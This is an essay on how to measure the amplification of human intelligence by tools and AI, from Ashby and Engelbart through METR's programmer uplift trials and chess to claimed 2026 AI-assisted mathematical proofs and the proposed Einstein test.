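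The extra selection comes from the people who compiled the directory in the first example, and from the thermostat's contact with the water in the second. Ashby generalised this in a 1961 paper, *What Is an Intelligent Machine?*, arguing that neither people nor machines can select better than chance without receiving and processing information.

A serious weakness of this measure is that someone must already know what counts as right. When Ashby imagined a machine that would find a better way to organise society, he supplied the conditions himself, including fewer than 100,000 unemployed and a minimum family income of £500 a year. Einstein's problem was finding the right conditions. In 1912 he mistakenly believed that weak, steady gravity leaves space flat. A perfect selecting machine given that condition would have searched every possible equation and rejected the correct one.

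Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence* makes a related criticism. Ashby dealt with choosing among options, but someone first has to draw the distinctions that create them. In 1907 nobody had a list of theories of gravity that included "gravity is the geometry of space and time", so nobody could have selected that theory.

Even when experts only have to choose between given options, they often disagree about which is right. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments and asked experienced researchers which proposal in each pair was better. Their first preferences matched those of other researchers only 53 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. After the raters had discussed their scores and Anthropic had kept only the confident ones, it estimated that researchers would agree with the final answers 77 per cent of the time. The best AI model matched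 the final answers 60 per cent of the time.

A judge who is right 77 per cent of the time supplies about 0.22 bits of information per comparison, while a perfect judge supplies one bit. Picking the best of a million proposals would take at least 90 independent comparisons at 77 per cent accuracy, compared with 20 for a perfect judge. At 60 per cent accuracy it would take nearly 700. These figures also count a judge as right when the judge agrees with other researchers, but the most original proposal may be the one that most of them dislike.

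### What to compare

Anyone who measures a tool has to decide whether to test the person alone, the tool alone or both together. Comparing the pair with the person gives the amplification. Comparing the pair with the tool shows whether the person still contributes anything, and comparing the tool with the person shows whether one could replace the other. METR uses a measure of this last kind to find out when AI agents cost more than people. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, this measure reveals a lot about what AI can do by itself but very little about how much AI speeds up human researchers.

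The result also depends on whether one measures time, quality or reach. Suppose a tool cuts one task from ten hours to eight, a speed-up of 1.25, and another from an hour to a minute, a speed-up of 60. A third task was impossible before, so like the house painter's gable it has no finite speed-up. The table shows how many times better off this person is under different ways of combining the figures.

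| Way of combining the tasks | Amplification factor |
|---|---|
| Total time on the two old tasks (11 hours ÷ 8 hours 1 minute) | 1.37 |
| Geometric mean of the two speed-ups | 8.7 |
| Ordinary mean of the two speed-ups | 30.6 |
| Any of these with the third task included | No finite value |

None of these is wrong. The first is right for somebody who does each of the old tasks equally often, but it changes if they do the short task more often. Counting solved problems avoids the infinite ratio, but the result depends on which problems are on the list. A person who goes from solving 40 problems in 100 to solving 60 has improved by a factor of 1.5. If the list also included 100 problems that anyone can solve, the factor would fall to 160/140, or about 1.14.

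It also matters whether the experimenter gives people a new tool or takes away one they are used to. Engelbart took the second approach. He wanted to know how a better way of writing down symbols would change people's thinking, and found it simpler to make an existing tool worse, so he tied a pencil to a brick. Writing the sentence "Augmentation is fundamentally a matter of organization" took 20 seconds with an ordinary pencil. With the brick attached, it took 42 seconds in letters large enough to write quickly, and the sentence ran on to another sheet. He adds that writing it twice tired the hand and arm.

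Writing was therefore 2.1 times as fast with the pencil as with the brick, but Engelbart was interested in much larger effects. He asked what civilisation would have been like if people had never had anything lighter than the brick to write with. He expected different forms of record-keeping and government, fewer people working out long arguments, and symbols that took less effort to draw.

His stopwatch could not measure any of that. A person who has just lost a pencil has an untrained arm and a notation designed for light pencils, so the test exaggerates how slowly someone who had always written with a brick would write. But the same person keeps every idea that centuries of easy writing produced, so the test also understates what the pencil has done for people. Yudkowsky's question about Intel engineers forced to use ten-year-old computers has both faults.

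### Programmers who thought they were faster

The best-known uplift study, an experiment that compares people working with a tool to people working without it, is METR's trial of AI tools for programmers in the first half of 2025. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes its design. METR recruited 16 experienced developers who maintained large open-source projects, meaning software whose code anyone can read and improve. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, each of which should take an hour or two, and estimated how long each would take. METR then randomly marked each task as AI allowed or AI forbidden. The developers made their estimates before they knew these assignments, so hopes about AI could not distort the estimates. The trial was not blind, though, because the developers knew when they were using AI.

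The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Davison reports in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI. Most of the developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, models that are now far out of date.

METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks. The table converts the results into speed-ups, where a figure below one means that AI slowed people down.

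| Who | Change in time with AI (range) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial, expected beforehand | −24% | 1.32 |
| 2025 trial, believed afterwards | −20% | 1.25 |
| 2025 trial, measured | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84 |
| Second trial, original developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.22 |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04 |

The ranges for the second trial include zero effect. METR thinks that developers probably gained more than its figures show, because many of them no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks because they might have had to do them without it. One admitted avoiding jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

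Leaving a few tasks out of a study can hide most of the gain. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 10 hours by hand and 9 hours with AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. The speed-up on all ten is 110/83, or 1.33. If the developer keeps the last one out of the study, METR measures 90/81, or 1.11.

The first trial had the same problem to some degree. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they had withheld tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, as well as large, open-ended work, because self-contained tasks seemed to suit the study better. A reader replied that this sounded like a search for reasons to dismiss the result. Both may have a point. People in that trial were wrong about their own speed, so a developer's memory of which tasks they left out may also be wrong.

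METR lists other difficulties with the second trial. It paid $50 an hour instead of $150, which probably put some people off. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. Others were less thorough on the half of their tasks where AI was forbidden, or didn't finish them all, and one finished none of them. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, and giving everyone the same tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI on all their tasks or on none. That would stop people choosing which tasks to submit, but even more of the AI enthusiasts might refuse to take part.

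Asking people how much a tool helps them is much cheaper than timing their work, and usually gives higher estimates. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. In March 2025, METR was midway through its first trial, in which developers worked more slowly with AI. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so both results could be right. But METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

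METR (2026) also gave little weight to a survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report, because of its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. It similarly discounted the estimates of Anthropic employees who put themselves at 12 times their normal productivity in October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR called these polls very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought on Slack, the company's messaging system, and because an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

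### What to count

Nate Rush, one of the researchers who ran METR's 2025 trial, told Davison that time is only one aspect of productivity and that there is no "one right metric". Researchers from MIT and the Wharton School studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and got very different factors for the same tools depending on what they counted. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports what happened when developers used AI agents that write code alongside them.

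| Output | Increase | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 741% | 8.4 |
| Pull requests (proposed changes to a project) | 65% | 1.65 |
| Software releases | 20% | 1.2 |

The factor shrinks at each step towards something a user would notice. The researchers attribute this to human bottlenecks, such as testing and reviewing the new code, which is another example of Amdahl's law. Depending on the step measured, one could truthfully describe the tool as an eightfold amplifier or say that it adds only a fifth.

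Inferring research productivity from code is harder. Kwa's estimate that Anthropic's researchers had become more than twice as productive assumes that a line of code is as good and as compact as it was before AI, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion. Benchmark scores don't depend on line counts, but they cover tasks with answers that are easy to check. METR warned, according to Infobae, that its measure of Anthropic's progress may therefore overstate the real improvement.

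### Beating the person or beating the machine

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
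|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% right | 73% right | 69% right |
| Identifying species of birds | 81% right | 73% right | 90% right |

In the first task the AI amplified people, raising their score from 55 to 69, but they would have done better by copying its answers. In the second, people knew enough about birds to tell when to trust it. More generally, the combination usually gained when people alone were better than the AI, and usually lost when the AI was better. Combinations also tended to lose on tasks that required a decision and did better on tasks that involved making something, such as text or images, though only about a tenth of the comparisons were of this second kind. The experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so most tested much weaker AI than people use now.

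Comparing a person using a tool with the better of the person alone and the tool alone is a strict test, and it isn't always the right one. A doctor deciding whether to buy a program needs to compare working with it to working without it. A hospital that could run the program without the doctor needs to compare the pair with whichever does better alone. Both comparisons matter for claims about amplifying intelligence. If the machine alone does as well as the pair, the person has gained access to good answers but hasn't become any better at finding them.

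Christoph Riedl and Ben Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, gave each of 667 people one score for solving problems alone and another for solving them with an AI, using questions in subjects such as mathematics and physics. Working with OpenAI's GPT-4o raised the share of right answers by 29 percentage points, and working with a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, raised it by 23. The two scores measured different abilities. People who were good at imagining what somebody else knows or thinks did better with the AI, but no better alone. So choosing which scientists get the tool by how well they work alone could mean choosing the wrong ones.

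Riedl and Weidmann used a statistical method that allows for the difficulty of each question. In its simplest form, the odds of a right answer are

odds = e^(ability − difficulty)

If a tool adds a fixed amount to ability, it multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same number on every question. If that number is four, odds of 1 to 1 (a 50 per cent chance) become 4 to 1 (80 per cent). On a harder question, odds of 1 to 4 (20 per cent) become 1 to 1 (50 per cent). The chance of a right answer rises by a factor of 1.6 on the first question and 2.5 on the second, but the odds rise fourfold on both.

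This is probably the closest thing to an amplification factor with a fixed meaning. It works only when the questions have known answers, the method's assumptions fit, and the person had some chance of success without the tool. Multiplying a zero chance by any factor gives zero, so the method can't measure reach either.

### Chess with a computer

In 1998 Garry Kasparov played a chess match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in which each could consult a computer during the games. About a month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. The match with computers ended 3–3. Kasparov later wrote that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Presumably both men played better with computers, but Topalov, who was weaker at calculating tactics, gained more.

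In 2005 an online chess tournament let people enter with any combination of players and computers. Grandmasters with strong machines took part, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three computers. Kasparov credited the way they steered the machines and compared the machines' suggestions. For several years people cited this result as evidence that a person plus a machine would beat either alone.

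As chess programs improved, human partners contributed less. By the late 2010s the best programs playing alone were at least as good as the same programs with a human partner. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882, and the best programs are now rated around 3600. These ratings come from different pools of players, so the gap is only rough, but under the rating formula a player rated 700 points below an opponent scores about one point in 57 games. In postal-style correspondence chess, where players may use programs, nearly all top-level games are now draws.

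An invented example shows why a human partner stops helping as a machine improves. Suppose a person and a machine each find the best move in 90 positions out of 100, and their mistakes are unrelated. When only one of them is right, it is equally likely to be the person or the machine, so a person with any sense of which to trust can improve on the machine's choices. Now suppose the machine improves to 99 positions out of 100. In 1,000 positions, the machine will be right and the person wrong 99 times, and the reverse will happen nine times. Unless the person can recognise those nine, they should never overrule the machine.

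By the first comparison, chess programs are among the greatest amplifiers ever made, since a beginner with a phone can now beat the world champion. By the second, the beginner contributes nothing, and most people would rightly not call the beginner a great chess mind. The computer Kasparov used in 1998 came closer to amplifying his thinking, though it improved his result far less than a phone improves a beginner's.

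### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests something closer to research than programming or chess. It measures what they call research taste, the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. At least two human experts, from a group of 24, attempted each of eight open-ended problems in AI research. An AI model then worked on the same problems. To keep programming skill out of the result, the model only designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, ran the experiments. Each run ended after 40 hours of computing on an advanced AI chip or 120 hours of elapsed time.

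Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing the model needed to match the best human attempt on each problem. A model that reached the same score with half the computing would have a multiplier of two. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human run. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only eight problems, and the true figure could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37.

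The rate of improvement depends on the measure. The best models' multiplier, measured by computing needed, has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The final scores of the same runs show no change of pace, with a doubling every 14.6 months throughout. One likely reason is that extra computing adds less and less to a score. Matching a slightly better result therefore takes much more computing, so the multiplier can rise quickly while the score rises slowly.

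TasteVal compares a tool alone with a person alone, so it does not measure how much an expert would gain from working with the model. It also leaves out picking the problem, the first part of Jaffe and Sherburn's own definition, because they supply the problems. This may not matter much for AI research, since companies already know they want better models, but choosing the problem is a large part of Einstein-style research.

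### A study that MIT disowned

In late 2024, a paper seemed to measure directly how far a tool amplifies scientists. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, described 1,018 scientists in the laboratory of a large American company. The company had supposedly given an AI tool for designing materials to randomly chosen teams at different times. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44 per cent more materials and filed 39 per cent more patents, and the company made 17 per cent more prototypes that used the new materials. It also reported that the best scientists nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third hardly gained.

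Newspapers reported the figures widely, and two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the paper. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the "provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. It did not explain what was wrong with the data, citing student privacy.

The paper should no longer count as evidence either way. It appealed to readers because it reported a random rollout, a large sample and an outcome, new materials, that sounded like discovery itself. Its numbers were large enough to be exciting, and they seemed plausible because they fell at each step from discovery to patent to product, as Amdahl's law would suggest. Readers couldn't check them because the company was anonymous and the data were private. METR, by contrast, released the data from both of its trials, though the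 results are less exciting. People still repeat the 44 per cent figure, often without knowing that MIT has rejected the paper.

### A calculator in 1913

If Einstein and Besso had been given an electronic pocket calculator in June 1913, when they began working out Mercury's orbit, each of these methods would have given a different answer about how far it amplified their minds.

Timing single sums would have made a calculator look very useful to Einstein. The person in Nordhaus's comparison takes 80 seconds to multiply two five-digit numbers by hand. Keying them into a calculator takes about ten, so the speed-up is about eight. A trial like METR's, which timed whole tasks, would have found a much smaller speed-up, because most of the work on Mercury was algebra, which a calculator doesn't do. If a calculator had saved a full month of the 96 it took to reach general relativity, the speed-up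 for the whole project would have been 96/95, or about 1.01.

If someone had asked Einstein, he would probably have given a figure closer to eight, because arithmetic is tedious and people notice when they no longer have to do it. The calculator would also have spared him the embarrassment of using a mass for the Sun that was ten times too large.

Ashby's measure, which counts in bits how many options someone rules out, would have ranked the calculator above Einstein. The product of two five-digit numbers can have ten digits, so getting it right means selecting one number out of about 10 billion, or 33 bits. Einstein's notebook already contained both the correct equations for weak gravity and other candidates. Choosing between two sets of equations is a single bit, but he took three years to choose correctly, and that choice mattered more than all the arithmetic. The measure leaves out how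 hard it is to know which option is right.

In the comparison of person, machine and pair, Einstein with a calculator would have done sums better than Einstein alone, and the calculator would have done nothing without somebody to press the keys. Counting results, as in the disowned study, would have been misleading. With faster arithmetic, Einstein and Besso might have derived more predictions from the Entwurf theory and published more papers about it, and the count would have risen although the theory was wrong.

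Taking the calculator away from Einstein again in 1915 would have annoyed him, as it annoyed METR's programmers, and shown mainly that he had got used to it. A test like TasteVal would have given him a problem, perhaps to find how far Mercury's orbit shifts under the Entwurf equations, and scored how efficiently he solved it. But the calculation that could have saved him years was the same one using equations he had already rejected. His score on the set problem would not have shown whether a tool made him more likely to try that calculation.

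## Whether AI systems change the answer

A pocket calculator only works out the sum its user enters, so it could never have suggested that Einstein try Mercury's orbit with the equations he had rejected. Current AI systems can make suggestions like that. They can also choose methods, propose constructions and write whole proofs, work that people used to do between calculations. Forecasts based on the history of tools assume that people will keep doing this work. For example, the 1.4-fold limit on Einstein's gain from perfect algebra depends on that assumption.

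Amdahl's law applies to AI systems too, but they may speed up a much larger share of the work than calculating machines did. The history of those machines doesn't show how much larger. The results of autumn 2026 are a better guide, as long as one asks who chose each problem, who had the idea and who understood the answer.

### Who had the idea

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI*, each solution took about three hours of computing on average, and the company had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. That is roughly one family of results for every eleven problems.

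One of the results proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns problems that are too hard to solve exactly, such as splitting a school into two teams so that as many friendships as possible run between the teams. A fast method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8 per cent of the best possible number. Khot's conjecture implies that no fast method can guarantee more, unless a huge class of seemingly hard problems is easy.

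Proofs in this area often rely on codes, which spread a short message over a very long string so that a checker can catch mistakes by reading only a few places. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. In messages that her husband quotes in Aaronson (2026), *The Mathocalypse*, she says that the model invented "a completely new bizarre code", unlike the two that specialists would have expected. She still thinks a proof with a more natural code may exist. Lean had checked the model's proof, but nobody yet understood it. Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help, and asked another OpenAI model, Astra, to piece together claims scattered through it.

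People contributed more to the 3SUM result. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers, and for decades nobody could lower the exponent. Many computer scientists assumed that nobody ever would, and used that assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lowered the exponent to 1.9992. They credit the discovery to Claude and say they understood, simplified, strengthened and extended it. Their method builds on one Don Coppersmith published in 1982 for multiplying long, thin tables of numbers. Only some entries of the resulting table matter for 3SUM, so the new method skips the steps needed only for the others. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches before, with better-known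 formulas, and failed. People had also established the link between 3SUM and these tables, to show that the table problem was hard. Because of that link, a faster method for the table problem also gave a faster one for 3SUM. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed within the month.

The new method's speed-up is negligible. For a million numbers, n^1.9992 is about 1 per cent less than n². Even if the methods were otherwise identical, a list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers for the new one to halve the work. But the new method overturned an assumption that a whole field had relied on, and an amplification factor based on time would not show that.

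The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is a claim from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero. It sets the tightest possible limits on how far the number of primes up to any point can differ from the estimate given by a simple formula. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two tools confirmed that it proves the hypothesis itself, not a similar statement, and several independent programs checked every step.

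Alpöge describes who did what in a letter that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Sergei Stepanov proved a simpler relative of the hypothesis using functions with multiple zeros, which are zeros where the derivative is zero too. Whole numbers have no neat equivalent of a derivative, so his method did not carry over. Alpöge writes that he decided to combine two ideas from a simplified setting, and found the matching situation in the full problem. Claude then proposed replacing the multiple zeros with repeated use of an operation called a theta lift, applied √X times when the sum runs up to X. If X is a million, that is a chain of a thousand lifts. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

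Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times (*AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, 2026) that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version used many things that people had "toyed with", but that the November proof looked completely different at first glance.

### What changed in physics

On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory makes mathematical sense in the four dimensions of space and time (Kagan-Kans, 2026, *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*). In its pure form, the theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used and trusted it since the 1970s without such a proof. The result is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The other half, showing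 that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, was still open in late November.

A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof. But in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof builds on. Moshkovitz similarly complained that the citations in the Unique Games paper were often irrelevant and confusing. Readers who rely only on a model's own paper may therefore credit the model with ideas that came from people.

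| Result | Who posed the problem | Where the main idea came from | What people did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique Games | Khot, 2002 | OpenAI's model | Tried to understand it |
| 3SUM | Computer scientists, decades ago | Claude, building on a method from 1982 | Simplified and extended it |
| Riemann hypothesis | Riemann, 1859 | Alpöge chose the direction, Claude supplied later steps | Checked and shortened it |
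| Yang–Mills | Mathematicians and physicists | OpenAI's model, building on earlier human work | Checked it and asked for credit |

In every row, people had stated the problem years before the machine solved it. All four proofs belong to the step in Einstein's diagram from axioms to their consequences. That step was hard for mathematicians because finding a proof takes ideas that no calculator could supply. People who think calculation was never the hard part treat the step as easy. They were right that arithmetic is a small part of thinking, but wrong if they concluded that machines could do only a small part of the deduction.

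Theoretical physicists have seen a similar change in their daily work. Kagan-Kans sums this up by saying that AI can now do the calculations. About six months before the article appeared, Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, tested a leading model on a problem he had solved but never published. It failed, but did better than he expected. He and a colleague then used other physicists' unpublished findings to assemble a set of problems that would each take a top researcher about a day. In September the leading models solved about 60 per cent of the problems, and by the time the set was complete GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90 per cent.

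These problems test more than calculation, since the model also has to find an approach. But each physicist had already chosen a question that had an answer and was worth a day's work. By Amdahl's law, instant answers to such questions save a theorist only the time once spent finding them. The gain is larger only if quick answers also help the theorist choose questions, or if the AI chooses them.

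Not all physicists welcome the change. Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures* (2026) profiles Sarah Demers, chair of physics at Yale, who thinks language models could both help and harm her field. Malone (2026), in *AI's black box problem*, worries about answers that people can't or don't understand. Witten's doubt that the Yang–Mills proof would change how physicists work makes sense, because they already believed what it proves.

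### How far the old record still holds

For pure mathematics, the past was a poor guide. A week before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis around 2035. Terence Tao had suggested "maybe 2050" 35 days before the announcement.

DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, explains why mathematics changed first. In mathematics and parts of computer science, a machine can propose an idea, test it and use the result in its next attempt, without waiting for anything outside the computer. One example is a public table of the largest known networks of 126 kinds. Each kind limits how many links a point may have and how many steps may separate any two points. New results replaced 192 records in 80 of the 126 entries between 1 January and 7 October 2026. DeBardeleben does not claim that AI caused all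 of these changes, and the table's history is incomplete.

DeBardeleben expects the shortage to move from reasoning to choosing questions, getting access to instruments, establishing what the evidence supports, and taking responsibility for decisions. He considers the objection that capable machines should also get better at choosing questions and weighing evidence, and answers that reasoning can't replace a measurement nobody has made. This is close to Kelly's complaint about thinkism, and the long delay between the electroweak theory and the detection of the particles it predicted supports it.

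General relativity falls between the two kinds of field. A machine could in principle have searched for Einstein's equations as fast as it could compute, but only observations could show that they describe nature.

### Solving and understanding

Some mathematicians think that counting solved problems measures the wrong thing. In September 2026 Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving them is only a proxy for understanding. In June Peter Scholze, another medallist, had similarly called human understanding the goal of mathematical research, in a comment quoted in *End of Civilization News*. He added that he works on his own ideas without AI.

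In a March interview quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Tao had explained why solving famous problems used to be a good proxy for mathematical understanding. He said mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to need new mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. When only people could solve such problems, whoever found the solution had to understand the new mathematics. Now a machine can produce the proof before people understand it, and they may or may not come to understand it later.

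Alpöge admitted that he was presenting the argument "before having mastered" the mathematics around it (Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The number theorist Brian Conrad criticised him for this (bdnews24, *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician*, 2026). The Fields medallist James Maynard was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and said that nobody fully understood it yet (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

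People may come to understand these results fairly soon. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that others quickly cut the 17 million lines to 300,000, and to 76,000 with extreme compression, and that Fields medallists have begun to understand the argument. Alman and Vassilevska Williams needed only weeks to turn Claude's discovery into a paper that specialists can follow. But the computer proof of the four-colour theorem has brought little new understanding in fifty years.

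The gain from AI could depend on how long people take to understand its results. If a mathematician spends 10% of the time choosing a problem, 60% finding a proof and 30% understanding it properly and explaining it, instant proofs would make the work 2.5 times as fast. If a machine's proof takes twice as long to understand and explain as the mathematician's own, the speedup falls to 1.43 times.

The medallists' objection is stronger for Einstein-style research than for most science. An engineer can use a faster algorithm without knowing why it works, but a new concept of time changes physics only when physicists can use it in their own reasoning.

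### Choosing the assumptions

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that present language models could not have made Einstein's leap from experience to new axioms. He thinks that models are good at induction, which finds patterns in data, and increasingly good at deduction, but that they lack abduction, the invention of an explanation for something surprising.

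In 1907 Newton's theory fitted almost everything that astronomers could measure, and Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly. Zahavy reasons that a system built to reduce its errors would have had almost nothing to reduce. It would probably have kept Newton's theory and added an unseen planet, as astronomers had already done when they proposed Vulcan. Zahavy also argues that Einstein got to the equivalence principle by imagining what a falling person would feel, and that a language model has no such sensations to draw on. Zahavy therefore suggests connecting models to simulated worlds in which they can act, for instance by cutting the cable of an imaginary lift.

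But Zahavy thinks a modern model could plausibly derive general relativity from the assumptions Einstein had in 1915. He thinks it might also have caught Einstein's mistake about weak gravity by leaving out different assumptions and seeing what followed. Zahavy lists seven requirements that Einstein wanted his theory to meet, which makes only 128 combinations to try. However, Einstein's mistaken belief that weak gravity leaves space flat was not on the list. It was hidden inside the requirement that the theory agree with Newton's, and nobody can drop an assumption they haven't noticed. Even if a model had noticed it, the speed-up could not have exceeded the 1.7 already allowed for unlimited algebra.

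The claim that models can't make the leap is less secure, because Zahavy supports it with a historical case and an argument about how models learn, but no experiment. A model needs errors to reduce during training, but once trained it can look for a theory that removes a contradiction, even if every measurement fits the current theory. Zahavy expects that an AI could spot the conflict between Maxwell's theory of light and Newton's absolute time. The fact behind the equivalence principle, that all bodies fall at the same rate, had also been in books for centuries. Einstein reached the principle by imagining the fall, but there may be other ways to reach it.

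Zahavy wrote this in January 2026 and limited the proposal to the physical sciences, so the proofs from the following autumn do not refute it. They make it harder to believe that models only rearrange what people have written, because the code in the Unique Games proof was new to a specialist. But the model built that code to prove a statement Khot had already chosen, whereas Einstein had no statement to prove.

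### The Einstein test

The Einstein test could settle the matter by giving an AI only what people knew before a great discovery and seeing whether it makes that discovery. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested cutting off a model's knowledge at 1911 and testing whether it can arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

The computer scientist David Harel and four co-authors worked out a fuller version in 2026. A committee of experts would choose a past breakthrough, without telling the AI's developers in advance, and assemble everything known before it. The AI would train only on that material. The testers would point it to the problems that scientists of the time faced and act as its research assistants. If it asked for an experiment that was possible at the time, they would supply the result, running the experiment if necessary. To pass, the AI would have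 to produce a solution formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

The choice of cut-off date matters because by 1911 Einstein had published the equivalence principle and used it to predict that gravity bends light. A model whose knowledge stopped then would already have the leap that Zahavy thinks models can't make, though it would still have to work out that gravity is geometric and find the equations. A cut-off of 1906 would test the leap as well.

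Pointing the AI to the right problems is also risky. Harel and his co-authors warn against hints that are obvious only in hindsight, but one of their own examples is to ask the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Time dilation is a consequence of special relativity, and physicists first measured it decades after 1905, so asking about it would give away much of the answer.

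The test doesn't work on the largest present models, because their training data includes Einstein's work. A few people have instead trained small models from scratch on old texts. Michael Hla trained one with a few billion parameters on writing from before 1900 and gave it descriptions of puzzling experiments. Most of its output was poor physics, but some of it stated that light comes in definite quantities of energy and suggested that gravity and acceleration are equivalent over small regions.

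Both the poor answers and the good ones are weak evidence about whether large language models can make Einstein's leap. A model that small reasons badly about everything, and the digitised writing from before 1900 amounts to hundreds of times less text than a leading model learns from. Suppose someone puts the probability that large models can make the leap at 50 per cent, and thinks a model this small would have a 1 per cent chance even if large ones can. If the small model fails, the first probability should drop only to 49.7 per cent. The good answers are weak evidence because a person who knew the right answer chose the questions and picked out the promising replies. Later prefaces and misdated scans can also introduce modern physics into a collection of old texts. A fairer comparison would put the same questions to a model of the same size trained on modern text, to see how much physics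 a model of that size can do.

Raju's unpublished problems avoid the difficulty on a small scale, because the full-sized models can't have read the answers. But they test a day's work rather than a change of concepts. Harel and his co-authors also describe a forward-looking version, in which an AI gets everything known today and tries to make a new breakthrough. In a similar attempt, Defector reports, an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens, roughly the length of 3,000 books, and failed to make a realistic quantum theory of gravity. People have been looking for such a theory for most of a century, so this failure doesn't show that AI is worse than they are at finding one.

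### An amplified person or a better machine

An AI that passed the Einstein test would have made the discovery alone, without amplifying anyone's intelligence, so the result would be evidence about the tool. Claims about intelligence amplification need evidence that a person using the tool can do something neither could do alone.

OpenAI's October release is almost entirely evidence about the tool. People chose the problems, most of which other mathematicians had already posed, and usually typed one prompt for each. Someone else typing the same prompts would presumably have got similar proofs. The users could prove far more with the model than alone, but they added almost nothing to what the model could do without them, like the beginner who beats the world chess champion by using a phone.

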